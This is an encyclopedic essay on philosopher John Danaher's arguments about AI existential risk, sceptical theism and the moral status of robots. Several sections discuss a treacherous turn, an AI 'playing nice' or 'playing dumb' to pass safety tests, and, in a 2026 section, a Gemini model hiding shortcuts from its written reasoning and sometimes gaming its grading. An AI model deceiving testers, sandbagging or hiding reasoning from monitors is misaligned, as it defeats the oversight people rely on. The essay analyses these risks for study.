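# John Danaher on AI risk, the moral status of robots, and life after work

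## Who John Danaher is and the ideas his arguments start from

John Danaher is a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Galway in Ireland who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence, robots and automation. He has criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI far more capable than humans could drive them extinct. Danaher holds that accepting Bostrom's reasoning would severely limit what anyone can claim to know. He has also argued that people have moral duties to any robot that consistently behaves, in the respects that matter, like a being to whom they already have such duties. He thinks people could live well in a world where machines do the work.

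Danaher trained in law, taking degrees at University College Cork and Trinity College Dublin and finishing a doctorate at Cork in 2011. He lectured at Keele University in the UK until July 2014, when he moved to Galway. The University of Galway lists him as Senior Lecturer and Associate Professor in its School of Law. His first papers, from 2010 and 2011, dealt with scientific evidence in court, including brain-based lie detection. In a 2024 interview, Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, he said he turned to technology because questions he had first met in science fiction, such as what separates a human from a machine, were becoming practical.

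Philosophy of religion began as a sideline for Danaher. The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2010) recommended his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions*, in a post of the same name, praising its explanations of recent work on religion. Danaher replied that he was a doctoral student in law and that religious philosophy was "just a hobby". The University of Galway's list of his publications includes a 2012 reply in *Religious Studies* and a 2014 journal article on sceptical theism, the view that when an evil seems pointless, humans know too little to conclude that God has no good reason to allow it.

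He applied that idea to AI almost at once. In July 2014 he blogged about parts of Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, and in 2015 the journal *Minds and Machines* published Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Harvard University Press published his book on life after work, *Automation and Utopia*, in 2019. In his 2020 article on robots, *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he named his position "ethical behaviourism".

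More recently he has studied how morality changes. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) distinguished eight ways the prospect of future upheavals in morality might bear on what people believe now, and endorsed none of them. By 2024 he was spending most of his research time on the history of technology and moral change, from the first farming societies onwards. In the newest paper on the university's list, written in 2025, he and Anil Sena Bayindir argued for recognising AI as an inventor.

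Danaher's method is easiest to see on his blog, where he takes an argument written in prose, rewrites it as numbered premises leading to a conclusion, and works out which line each objection attacks and how a defender could reply. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)*, the opening post of a 2014 series, he put understanding Bostrom's arguments ahead of criticising them. The numbering continues from post to post. Bostrom's argument takes up lines 1 to 6, an objection is line 7, Bostrom's reply is line 8, and a diagram shows how they connect. This layout makes it easy to tell whether an objection denies a premise. The proposal to test an AI before releasing it, for instance, denies none of Bostrom's premises, as Danaher points out, but offers a way to avoid the bad outcome even if they are all true.

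The drawback is that the numbered argument is partly Danaher's own, because Bostrom never set out his case formally. Danaher says where he has altered a definition, but a critic who refutes a numbered step still has to check that Bostrom's case depends on it. In the 2015 article, Danaher wrote that he wanted to "debug" the case for AI risk and so make it stronger.

### Bostrom's case for doom

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at achieving its goals across almost every domain. A chess computer does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom fears that such a system would pose an existential risk, by which he means a threat to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to ruin its prospects for good. On 29 July 2014 Danaher set out the argument on Philosophical Disquisitions in six lines, which run roughly as follows:

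1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, and so be in a position to shape the future of life from Earth.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence will be benevolent.
3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence is likely to pursue certain sub-goals, among them acquiring resources without limit.
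4. Therefore the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike any human's, and would probably have reason to keep acquiring resources.
5. Human bodies consist of useful resources, and humans need many more resources to survive.
6. Therefore the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

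The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It appears as early as 2003, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

That early paper also gives some reasons for line 1. Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days rather than years, and that a superintelligence would then develop new technology, including weapons, much faster than people can. A paperclip maximiser with such a lead could kill its opponents, persuade them or block whatever they tried. Danaher's posts take line 1 as given, although it depends more than the other premises on how AI development goes. If several developers reached superintelligence within weeks of one another, perhaps none would get a decisive lead. This would also weaken line 3, since Bostrom conceded in *The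 Superintelligent Will* (2012) that rivals of similar power complicate a machine's reasons for acquiring resources.

Line 2 is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher shows how little this definition requires by imagining a person who wants above all to count blades of grass. A philosopher might well call that person irrational, whereas an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are properly ordered and lead to action. Bostrom's view is closer to the economist's. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals,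 and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The main objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral philosophy. If there are moral facts, and anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them, then a superintelligence might leave humans alone, since it would presumably grasp more of these facts than humans do. Bostrom gives three replies: a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh the motivation that comes from any moral belief; skill at reaching goals might not bring moral beliefs with it; and a machine could be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Danaher expects a convinced moral realist to reject the first reply, because on that view true moral beliefs override everything else. He finds the second harder to answer. He leans towards some version of the objection himself, but concludes that people should proceed "as if"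 the orthogonality thesis is true, because the objection is uncertain and the stakes are high. This is a sensible rule for building machines, but it doesn't make line 2 more probable.

Line 3, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for nearly every goal. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, has better technology, and controls more matter and energy. A modest goal doesn't reliably prevent a machine from pursuing these means. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32, as long as the checking didn't interfere with anything it cared about.

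With line 5 added, the paperclip maximiser is lethal without any hostility towards people, because their bodies contain usable atoms and their farms and power stations take up land and energy that could go into paperclips. The conclusion concerns only what *could* happen, since lines 1 to 3 describe what a machine could, can or is likely to do, and no later line supplies a probability. Danaher calls the argument "highly speculative", but in the 2015 article he does not challenge its premises. He asks what standard of proof people should apply to claims about what a superintelligence might do.

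Developers could test an AI thoroughly before they release it, but Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak or under test and turns on people once it is strong enough. Developers could also give the AI harmless goals, a suggestion Danaher takes up in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014). Bostrom replies that programmers overlook ways of meeting a goal that no human would consider. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers rule out interfering with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of such cases. He sees no easy way to decide whether outlandish possibilities become probable once a machine is capable enough.

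### Moral status, sentience and behaviour

Besides the danger to humans, Bostrom's book describes an AI that runs a simulation containing conscious beings and then tortures or deletes them. Retelling this case on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher remarked in passing that being conscious and having a moral status that should make people care "may be different". *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also discusses both the moral status of machines and the harm that machines could do.

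A being has moral status when duties owed to it limit how others may treat it. Someone who beats a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, whereas someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Legal rights are different, because legislatures and courts create them and can grant them for many reasons. A company can own land and sue its debtors, though few people think anyone could be cruel to it. Conversely, slaveholding states denied basic legal rights to people who had the same moral status as everyone else. A parliament could therefore make robots legal persons to simplify insurance claims without settling whether they have moral status.

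The most common account bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham made the capacity to suffer the test for whether animals have moral status. Bostrom relies on a similar idea in his 2003 paper, where he proposes that many "sentient creatures" besides humans should share in the benefits of superintelligence. Other accounts base moral status on different traits. Immanuel Kant, for example, tied it to reason and denied it to animals.

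Sentience is hard to use as a test of moral status because nobody can observe another being's experience directly. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers describes an extreme case, the philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a human and talks, flinches and complains of toothache but has no experience. Chalmers does not believe that zombies exist, but he argues that they are conceivable and that, if they are, the physical facts about a person do not settle whether that person is conscious. His critics reply that people find zombies conceivable only because they have not thought the case through.

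Chalmers's zombies are physical copies of humans that feel nothing. The worry about robots assumes much less, only that a machine made of metal and silicon might behave like a human while feeling nothing. A philosopher who thinks zombies are impossible can still take this possibility seriously, since the robot's different materials and design might be what deprives it of experience.

In psychology and philosophy, "behaviourism" refers to two different views of how much behaviour can reveal about a mind. Methodological behaviourism is the rule that researchers should study only what can be observed. A psychologist who follows it records how often a rat presses a lever and how the rate changes when food follows, but leaves out the rat's feelings because no second observer could check them. The psychologist can do this without taking a position on whether the rat has feelings. Danaher (Philosophical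 Disquisitions, 2017) describes the behaviourism of John Watson and B. F. Skinner, the psychologists who made the approach famous, as largely methodological.

Ontological behaviourism is the theory that mental states are nothing but behaviour or dispositions to behave. On this view, being in pain is just wincing, groaning and pulling one's hand from the stove, or being disposed to do so. The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the theory in the 1960s by imagining people who feel pain as intensely as anyone else but have trained themselves never to show it. If such people are possible, there is more to pain than pain behaviour. An actor who writhes convincingly on stage also raises doubt about the theory, because the actor shows pain behaviour without being in pain.

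An ontological behaviourist has to deny that a robot could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing, because on that theory a machine with all of a person's behaviour and dispositions already has the mental states. A methodological behaviourist can allow that such a robot might feel nothing, and decline to investigate whether it does. Danaher's ethical behaviourism is the claim that observable behaviour is enough evidence to justify ascribing moral status. Because this is a claim about evidence, he can defend it without holding that pain is nothing but behaviour.

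## Whether testing can show that a superintelligence is safe

Critics of Bostrom propose testing a superintelligence before releasing it, much as engineers test self-driving software in restricted conditions before allowing it onto public roads. Developers would keep it in a "box", a closed environment containing a simulated world, and put it through situations that resemble real ones. If it behaved benevolently in trial after trial, they could conclude that it was benevolent and let it out. Danaher calls this the empirical testing objection. It relies on induction, since it uses the AI's behavior so far to predict how it will behave later.

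Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn is that a friendly AI and an unfriendly one might pass the same safety tests. An AI whose goals would horrify its developers has a reason to behave well while confined, because good behaviour gets it released. Danaher distinguishes two ways of cheating. An AI that "plays nice" shows everything it can do but does only what suits people. An AI that "plays dumb" deliberately fails some of the harder tests so that its abilities don't alarm anyone. Bostrom also imagines an AI that lets its developers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. Monitoring the AI's internal workings might not help, since an AI that expected this could adjust its thinking.

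Danaher was at first unsure how far Bostrom meant to take the idea of a treacherous turn. In July 2014 he wrote that he would expect Bostrom, who thinks in probabilities, to discount the threat heavily if there were plenty of reassuring evidence, but that Bostrom includes no such qualification in the chapter on doom. In the 2015 article Danaher settled on the stronger reading, that the treacherous turn permanently changes what tests can establish. Bostrom uses the idea against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

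The other safeguard in Danaher's 2014 posts on Philosophical Disquisitions is to give the AI harmless goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has worked with Bostrom, thinks that goals that were nearly right would not be good enough, just as a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted. Bostrom adds that an AI told to make people happy might understand exactly what its programmers meant, but only pretend to share that goal until it was too strong for them to correct. Programmers would have to watch how the AI behaved to know whether they had succeeded, so this safeguard also depends on testing.

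### The parallel with sceptical theism

Danaher recognised Bostrom's reasoning from debates in the philosophy of religion. One common argument against God's existence starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow such suffering only if some greater good required it. No greater good seems to require it, so probably none does, and such a God probably doesn't exist.

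Sceptical theists reject the step from "it seems" to "probably". In the version Danaher takes from Michael Bergmann, people have no good reason to think that the goods and evils they know about are representative of all that exist. So God may have a reason for the deer's suffering that humans cannot grasp.

Bostrom's reply to the empirical testing objection has the same structure. Critics infer how things are from how they seem, and Bostrom rejects the inference by appealing to a mind far superior to theirs, whose long-term purposes they cannot infer from its behaviour. Danaher concedes three differences. Theists take God to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, whereas a superintelligence need only be far ahead of people. They also believe God made the universe, so everything in it is some evidence of his character, and nothing similar holds for an AI. Finally, they reject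 an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom rejects one from apparent goodness.

Danaher thinks the analogy holds despite these differences. But another difference makes Bostrom's position easier to defend. A sceptical theist appeals to reasons beyond human understanding, whereas anyone can understand why an AI would hide goals that people would stop it from pursuing. Danaher gives the example of an academic who pretends to be bored by a colleague's research in order to steal it. So someone can take the treacherous turn seriously without any general doubt about what humans can know.

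Critics of sceptical theism say that it has serious practical consequences. Suppose you are walking in the woods and find a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and near death. Obviously you should help. Yet a sceptical theist believes that, for all anyone knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. Helping might therefore prevent that good, though walking on might permit a great evil. The philosopher Scott Sehon concludes that a consistent sceptical theist should suffer from moral paralysis. He uses the example to press sceptical theists to give up their answer to the problem of evil. Some of them reply that their scepticism has no such consequence, and Danaher does not judge who is right.

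Danaher briefly mentions another problem with sceptical theism that is closer to the case of AI. Erik Wielenberg has argued that sceptical theists cannot tell whether God is lying to them, since God might have reasons for lying that they cannot imagine.

### Absurd suspicion, or a reason to stop

If a clever enough AI would conceal its abilities, one might already be doing so. In 2015 Danaher suggested that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a computer that had won a television quiz, might be hiding its abilities and waiting to act. Bostrom allows for a brief moment when an AI has first realised that it needs to deceive people but has not yet hidden the evidence. Danaher pointed out that nobody had been looking for such a moment.

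Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, objected that this was unfair to Bostrom, because people knew enough about how existing systems worked to be confident that none had reached that point. In a summary of the article for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher conceded that he had been "pushing things too far". He still made the weaker claim that people trying to build a superintelligence could easily create a treacherous one without noticing, because they have no good idea what to look for.

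Danaher draws two opposing arguments from all this. The first is a reductio, which rejects an idea because absurd beliefs follow from it:

1. If an idea commits people to absurd beliefs, they ought to abandon or revise it.
2. Bostrom's concept of the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs.
3. Therefore, they ought to abandon or revise Bostrom's concept of the treacherous turn.

Danaher gives two reasons for line 2. First, people constantly predict what a machine will do from what it has done, and this has worked reasonably well for AI engineers. Second, the treacherous turn resembles David Hume's doubt about induction. Hume argued that nobody can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just from the fact that it has risen every day so far. He was right in a sense, but people rightly ignore the point in everyday life. If the reductio succeeds, AI may still be dangerous, but developers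 can keep relying on cautious tests.

The comparison with Hume is the weaker of these reasons. Hume's doubt applies to every prediction from experience, whereas Bostrom has a specific reason to distrust one kind of evidence. The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on how likely a treacherous AI is to fail. Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being treacherous, that a treacherous AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, and that a safe AI always passes. If the tests are independent, a treacherous AI has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 60 in a row, and 60 passes reduce the chance of treachery from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if a treacherous AI never fails, the tests can't distinguish it from a safe one, and even 6,000 passes leave the chance at 10 per cent.

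Danaher's second argument is that Bostrom's reasoning supports an even stronger conclusion than Bostrom draws. People can imagine only a few of the things a superintelligence might do, so they can't dismiss a scenario as outlandish. If Bostrom is right about this, Danaher says, developers should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system is already waiting to turn on people. One of the differences he concedes between the AI and religious cases makes the AI case worse, because testers would see a superintelligence only in an artificial box, while believers can look for evidence of God's intentions everywhere. Danaher also thinks that the benefits of AI don't answer the argument, because people who can't rule out a treacherous turn can't know that an AI that helps them now will prove good for them in the end.

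This last step also undermines the case for a shutdown. If ignorance about the distant future cancels the apparent benefits of AI, it also cancels the apparent benefits of stopping, since for all anyone knows an abandoned project would have prevented some worse disaster. We would be paralysed, like the sceptical theist in the woods. Danaher needs a reason to think that harm is more likely than benefit. Bostrom's claim that most goals would lead a machine to acquire resources might provide one, but it assumes we know something about how a superintelligence would behave.

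Danaher endorses neither argument. He asks what the "modal standard" should be, that is, how possible or probable a scenario must be before it counts. He partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that an infinitesimal chance of existential catastrophe is too small to take seriously, but a chance of .05 or .1 may be enough. This doesn't help with the treacherous turn, because Bostrom doesn't give a probability for it.

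The same problem appears in the 2014 posts, where Danaher discusses what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. Like the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, an AI with a modest goal might build on an enormous scale to make sure of achieving it. Bostrom thinks a target of 95 per cent certainty might not help, since the AI could still choose a bizarre way of reaching it. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, praises Danaher's summary of this part and suggests that machines with short time horizons, or with goals that take few resources to fulfil, would have less reason to build on this scale. Bostrom treats the endless checking as a failure. A tester who refused to release any AI while the slightest chance of treachery remained would make a similar mistake.

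### Suspicion in practice

Line 2 of the reductio is harder to defend in 2026, because developers now investigate the possibilities that Danaher thought it might be absurd to worry about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Misalignment here means roughly that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first claim concerns what Danaher calls playing dumb, and the second largely concerns playing nice. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

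METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

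Jurkovic and colleagues did not catch a model deceiving its testers, and doubts about a method are not evidence that it has missed something. But those doubts do undermine Danaher's first reason for line 2, that it is absurd to question inductions that have worked well so far. Here evaluators questioned them for good reasons and still reached a judgement about the risk. However, their main ground for reassurance, the models' limited capabilities, would disappear with a superintelligence, which would not be limited in the same way. Sotala's ground was different, namely that people understood how the systems worked.

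Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it for signs of misbehaviour is one of the main ways developers can catch a deceptive model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in the same month, describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in this reasoning about taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

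Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61 per cent less common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

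This is a real gap between how a model seems and how it is, but strategic deception isn't needed to explain it. Training discouraged the model from writing certain things, and it wrote them less. A treacherous turn would also require a goal that the model keeps beyond the test, some understanding that people would interfere with it, and a plan to wait until they could not. The figures aren't evidence of any of these. They also come from a small run that was not part of any production model, and Google found the gap through ordinary empirical work, by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

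Still, the result matters for testing, because a model that hides its intentions might reveal them in its written reasoning, and penalising that reasoning makes this less likely. The 5 per cent chance of a slip in the calculation above would shrink, and each passed test would be weaker evidence of safety. Developers can therefore weaken their own evidence by accident, whether or not any AI is trying to deceive them, so it is sensible to check for this. The extreme view that no evidence of any kind could ever make an AI's good behaviour more credible remains absurd.

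### Danaher's later view of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics such as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson dismissed this risk as a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed that both sides use the methods companies use to manage risk, such as a matrix that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rated runaway AI that causes human extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination by AI systems as extremely high in likelihood but lower in impact.

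On this approach, even unlikely risks should be taken into account, but the response should be proportionate. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. This gives Danaher options between the reductio and the a fortiori, since a developer could take the treacherous turn seriously without trusting tests completely or abandoning AI. But the matrix doesn't settle the question he asked in 2015, because someone still has to estimate how likely runaway AI is before putting it in the "low likelihood" row. Sætra and Danaher say their placements are only illustrative, and they recognise that some critics would reject the exercise on the grounds that the choice of which risks to discuss is political.

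A year earlier, in *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher had asked whether it is reasonable to believe that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. As the philosopher Peter Königs explains, a techno-optimist in Danaher's sense must think that technology makes the world good, not merely better. Danaher rejects the strong form of this view, that technology is certain to make the world good, because nobody can predict technology far enough ahead.

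Danaher defends a modest form of techno-optimism consisting of four claims. Technology could help good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together, including the institutions they build. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act in ways that succeed. They should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

This is in tension with the 2015 article, where Danaher objected that "merely possible" scenarios carried great weight in the debate about AI risk. Here, the possibility of a good outcome is enough to start an argument for optimism. He argues in defence that hope can help to bring about what people hope for. But fear can be useful too, if it leads developers to test more carefully. Danaher supports the third claim with psychological studies of individuals, including patients with HIV or breast cancer, among whom those with positive beliefs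 about their own agency tended to do better. Extending these findings to humanity as a whole is a large step. Hope may reduce patients' stress and help them take better care of their health, but it may also make developers too quick to believe a reassuring test.

The modest view also assumes that people will keep enough control over technology to choose their goals and correct their mistakes. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could take that control away.

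## Whether behaviour is enough to give a robot moral status

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face that can smile, smirk and raise its eyebrows. Joanna Bryson called this insulting, because the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many people, particularly women and migrant workers. Sarah Porter, who founded a conference on AI, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk. Her joke depends on the assumption that acting like a person can't be enough to give a machine moral status.

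Danaher thinks it can be enough, if the performance is good and consistent. He takes no position on whether Sophia or any other existing robot qualifies. His argument in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* runs roughly as follows:

1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status.
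2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot meets the condition in line 1 if it consistently behaves like the other being in the respects that matter. The equivalence only has to be rough, because no two people behave exactly alike. A robot that never sweats or scratches its nose could still qualify.

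Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that behaviour is sufficient evidence of moral status. He accepts that sentience may be what gives a being its status, but he thinks nobody can be expected to act on a difference they cannot detect. He would therefore treat a philosophical zombie exactly like a person. Behaviour is not necessary on this view, so a being that behaves like nothing familiar might have moral status for some other reason.

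Danaher uses "behaviour" to mean everything others can observe about a being, including its brain activity. He still gives priority to what the being says and does, because neuroscientists learn that a pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel.

Danaher derives a comparative principle from this. If two beings behave in much the same way, and people justify their duties to one by its behaviour, they must either accept the same duties to the other or stop relying on that behaviour.

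Some people think it is wrong to kick a dog because the dog feels pain, and believe it feels pain because it yelps, recoils and afterwards avoids the person who kicked it. If a robot does the same things, they must either accept that kicking the robot is wrong too or find better evidence of pain in dogs. They might look at whether a dog guards an injured leg or stops eating. Danaher expects any such evidence to be more behaviour, which another robot could match.

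The principle leaves out a third possibility, that yelping is good evidence of pain in dogs but poor evidence in robots. A wet street is normally good evidence of rain, but not if you have just watched a street-cleaning lorry go past. Danaher needs to show that nothing people know about robots similarly weakens the evidence from their behaviour, and he considers seven objections to that claim.

### Material, origin and deception

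One objection is that robots are made of the wrong material. Danaher asks you to imagine learning that your spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. Your spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to conclude that you no longer owe them anything. He also imagines doctors replacing a spouse's body parts one by one with devices that do the same work. No single replacement seems to remove the spouse's moral status.

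These cases count strongly against the view that only flesh can have moral status. Schwitzgebel, in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, similarly expects that if aliens traded their technology and stories with us, only a few philosophers would wonder whether they had experiences. But what a being is made of could still be evidence of whether it has experiences. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, points out that a dog has nerves and a central nervous system like ours, inherited from ancestors we share. That gives us a reason beyond its yelp to believe it feels pain, which we don't have with a robot. The alien spouse lacks this shared biology too, but presumably nobody built the spouse to seem loving.

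The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that a robot's behaviour gives us no good reason to believe it has an inner life as long as its programming can explain that behaviour. Danaher replies that people can also be products of design. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, and those children would have the same moral status as any others. He adds that evolution is itself a kind of design process, and that some engineers imitate it.

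This reply refutes the claim that nothing manufactured could have moral status, but Smids notes that Hauskeller never made it. Smids thinks ethical behaviourism works best as an inference to the best explanation, in which people believe whatever would best explain what they observe. Simply comparing robots with known animals would be too narrow. An engineer could build a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. It would resemble no single animal, but if a robot dog with the same processing deserved concern, this robot would too.

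Pain is the best explanation for a real dog's yelp. A robot dog might yelp because it feels pain or because its designers made it simulate pain. Smids finds the second explanation far more plausible, since nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and real pain would not improve the robot's outward performance. Knowing how the robot was designed therefore weakens the evidence from its behaviour.

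Smids's argument is convincing for a robot that plays a recorded yelp whenever a sensor detects a blow. It is less convincing for a robot that learns on its own to protect a damaged leg and to give up rewards to avoid further damage. Its designers might not know why it does this. Design and pain are also compatible explanations of a robot's behaviour, since engineers might one day make a robot act as if it were in pain by building one that feels pain. Smids allows for this possibility but sees no evidence of it in current robots.

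In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a 2021 reply to critics, Danaher accepted that his theory can take the form of an inference to the best explanation. He also conceded that he can't be strictly neutral about what gives a being moral status, because pain behaviour matters only if sentience does. But he maintained that other evidence is less reliable than behaviour and so can't defeat it.

Köhler (2023) argues in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* that such a theory can't avoid disputes about the nature of minds. He uses the example of Blockhead, a machine that behaves just like a particular person because a chip inside it lists a response to everything that could happen in that person's life. If a boulder were about to crush either the person or the machine, you should obviously save the person.

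Danaher can answer that Blockhead has nothing like the workings of a brain, and he counts such workings as behaviour. But Köhler points out that Danaher's verdicts then match those of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in relation to a being's inputs, outputs and other mental states. Köhler's next example is a robot body controlled by everyone on Earth, with each person acting as one neuron by making phone calls. People who think this system has no mind will happily shut it down to save a human, but they will face a real dilemma if they come to believe it has one.

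There are also theories on which mental states depend on evolutionary history. If one of them is true, a manufactured android could behave exactly like a person and have no mind. Danaher could reply that he treats behaviour as evidence of a mind, and that good evidence sometimes misleads. But then that evidence is only as good as our reasons for rejecting those theories, so he can't leave the question of what minds are to other philosophers.

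The objection from deception is that manufacturers will make robots imitate feelings that they don't have. Danaher compares this with a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. You suspect the friend is lying. If you see the friend running and jumping the next day, and nobody else has heard about the leg, you have good reason to think the injury was faked. If the friend limps everywhere and complains to everyone, you have no such reason. In both cases further behaviour is enough to decide the question, and Danaher would apply the same consistency check to robots.

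Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, call social robots "fundamentally deceptive". A robot that seems attentive because it holds someone's gaze may only be tracking their face. They describe one robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets", and they doubt that knowing how such a robot works is enough to protect people from its influence. Danaher would say that they assume the robot has no inner life, which is the point in dispute. His check would still catch some of the tricks they describe. For example, a robot can close its eyes to signal that it isn't watching while it records through a camera elsewhere, and people could discover this if it later showed that it knew what had happened.

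But the check works on the friend partly because a false limp is tiring to keep up, and a robot can keep one up indefinitely. As with tests for a treacherous turn, consistent behaviour is strong evidence only if a fake would probably have been inconsistent at some point.

Danaher's other four objections are that robots exist to serve their owners, that moral status depends on a being's relationships with people, that replaceable parts and backed-up memories make robots too strange to need protection, and that the differences might matter together even if none matters alone.

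### Cognition as an alternative

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, agrees with Danaher that comparison is the right method, but would compare how beings think as well as how they act. Under his "cognitive equivalence" approach, evidence might include memory of past events, awareness of one's own thoughts, and an internal system that registers things as desirable or undesirable. He imagines a deep-sea slug that responds to injury much as a more complex animal does, but through mechanisms in its skin and without a central nervous system. Shevlin thinks the missing cognitive architecture counts against giving the slug moral status.

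Danaher replies that this assumes what Shevlin has to prove. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most humans have but behave fairly normally, and nobody should doubt their moral status. He also argues that evidence about cognition ultimately comes from behaviour. Scientists learned what brain regions do by observing people with damage to them, such as patients who could no longer form long-term memories.

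This may be true of how scientists came to understand the brain, but it doesn't follow that behaviour should always outweigh other evidence. People could judge the first thermometers only by what felt hot and cold, yet a thermometer can now show that someone who is shivering has a fever. Similarly, a theory of pain built from behaviour might show that one yelp comes from pain and another from a recording.

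Danaher acknowledges a "bootstrapping paradox", in which we need behaviour to discover how a mind works but need assumptions about minds to interpret behaviour. He suspects that people began with their own experience and how it connected with their actions. That starting point is more secure for a dog, which resembles us in both internal makeup and behaviour, than for a robot that resembles us only in behaviour.

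### How much behaviour is enough

Even someone who accepts line 1 has to decide how much a robot must be able to do to have moral status. Danaher considers a high threshold, that of a competent adult, and a low one, that of a chicken or a mouse. A high threshold would reassure sceptics and guard against people's tendency to see minds in things that lack them. But it might exclude robots that deserve concern, and in 2020 he thought excluding them was a worse mistake than including robots that don't deserve it. Some robots may already meet a low threshold, or soon will.

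Danaher also compares robots with people who have severe and permanent cognitive or physical disabilities. Everyone should agree that these people have moral status, although some can do very little. He cites the disability-rights scholars Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, who argue that any sign of purpose in a disabled person's action should count as evidence of intention. He asks why a robot should have to do more if so little behaviour is enough for a person.

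Philosophers have long used such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, people with cognitive disabilities have served as test cases in debates about whether self-consciousness and practical rationality can justify treating humans and animals differently. Danaher recognises that his own version can seem to insult people who fought hard for recognition, and that it risks underestimating what they can do. He says the comparison with animals would be enough for his argument.

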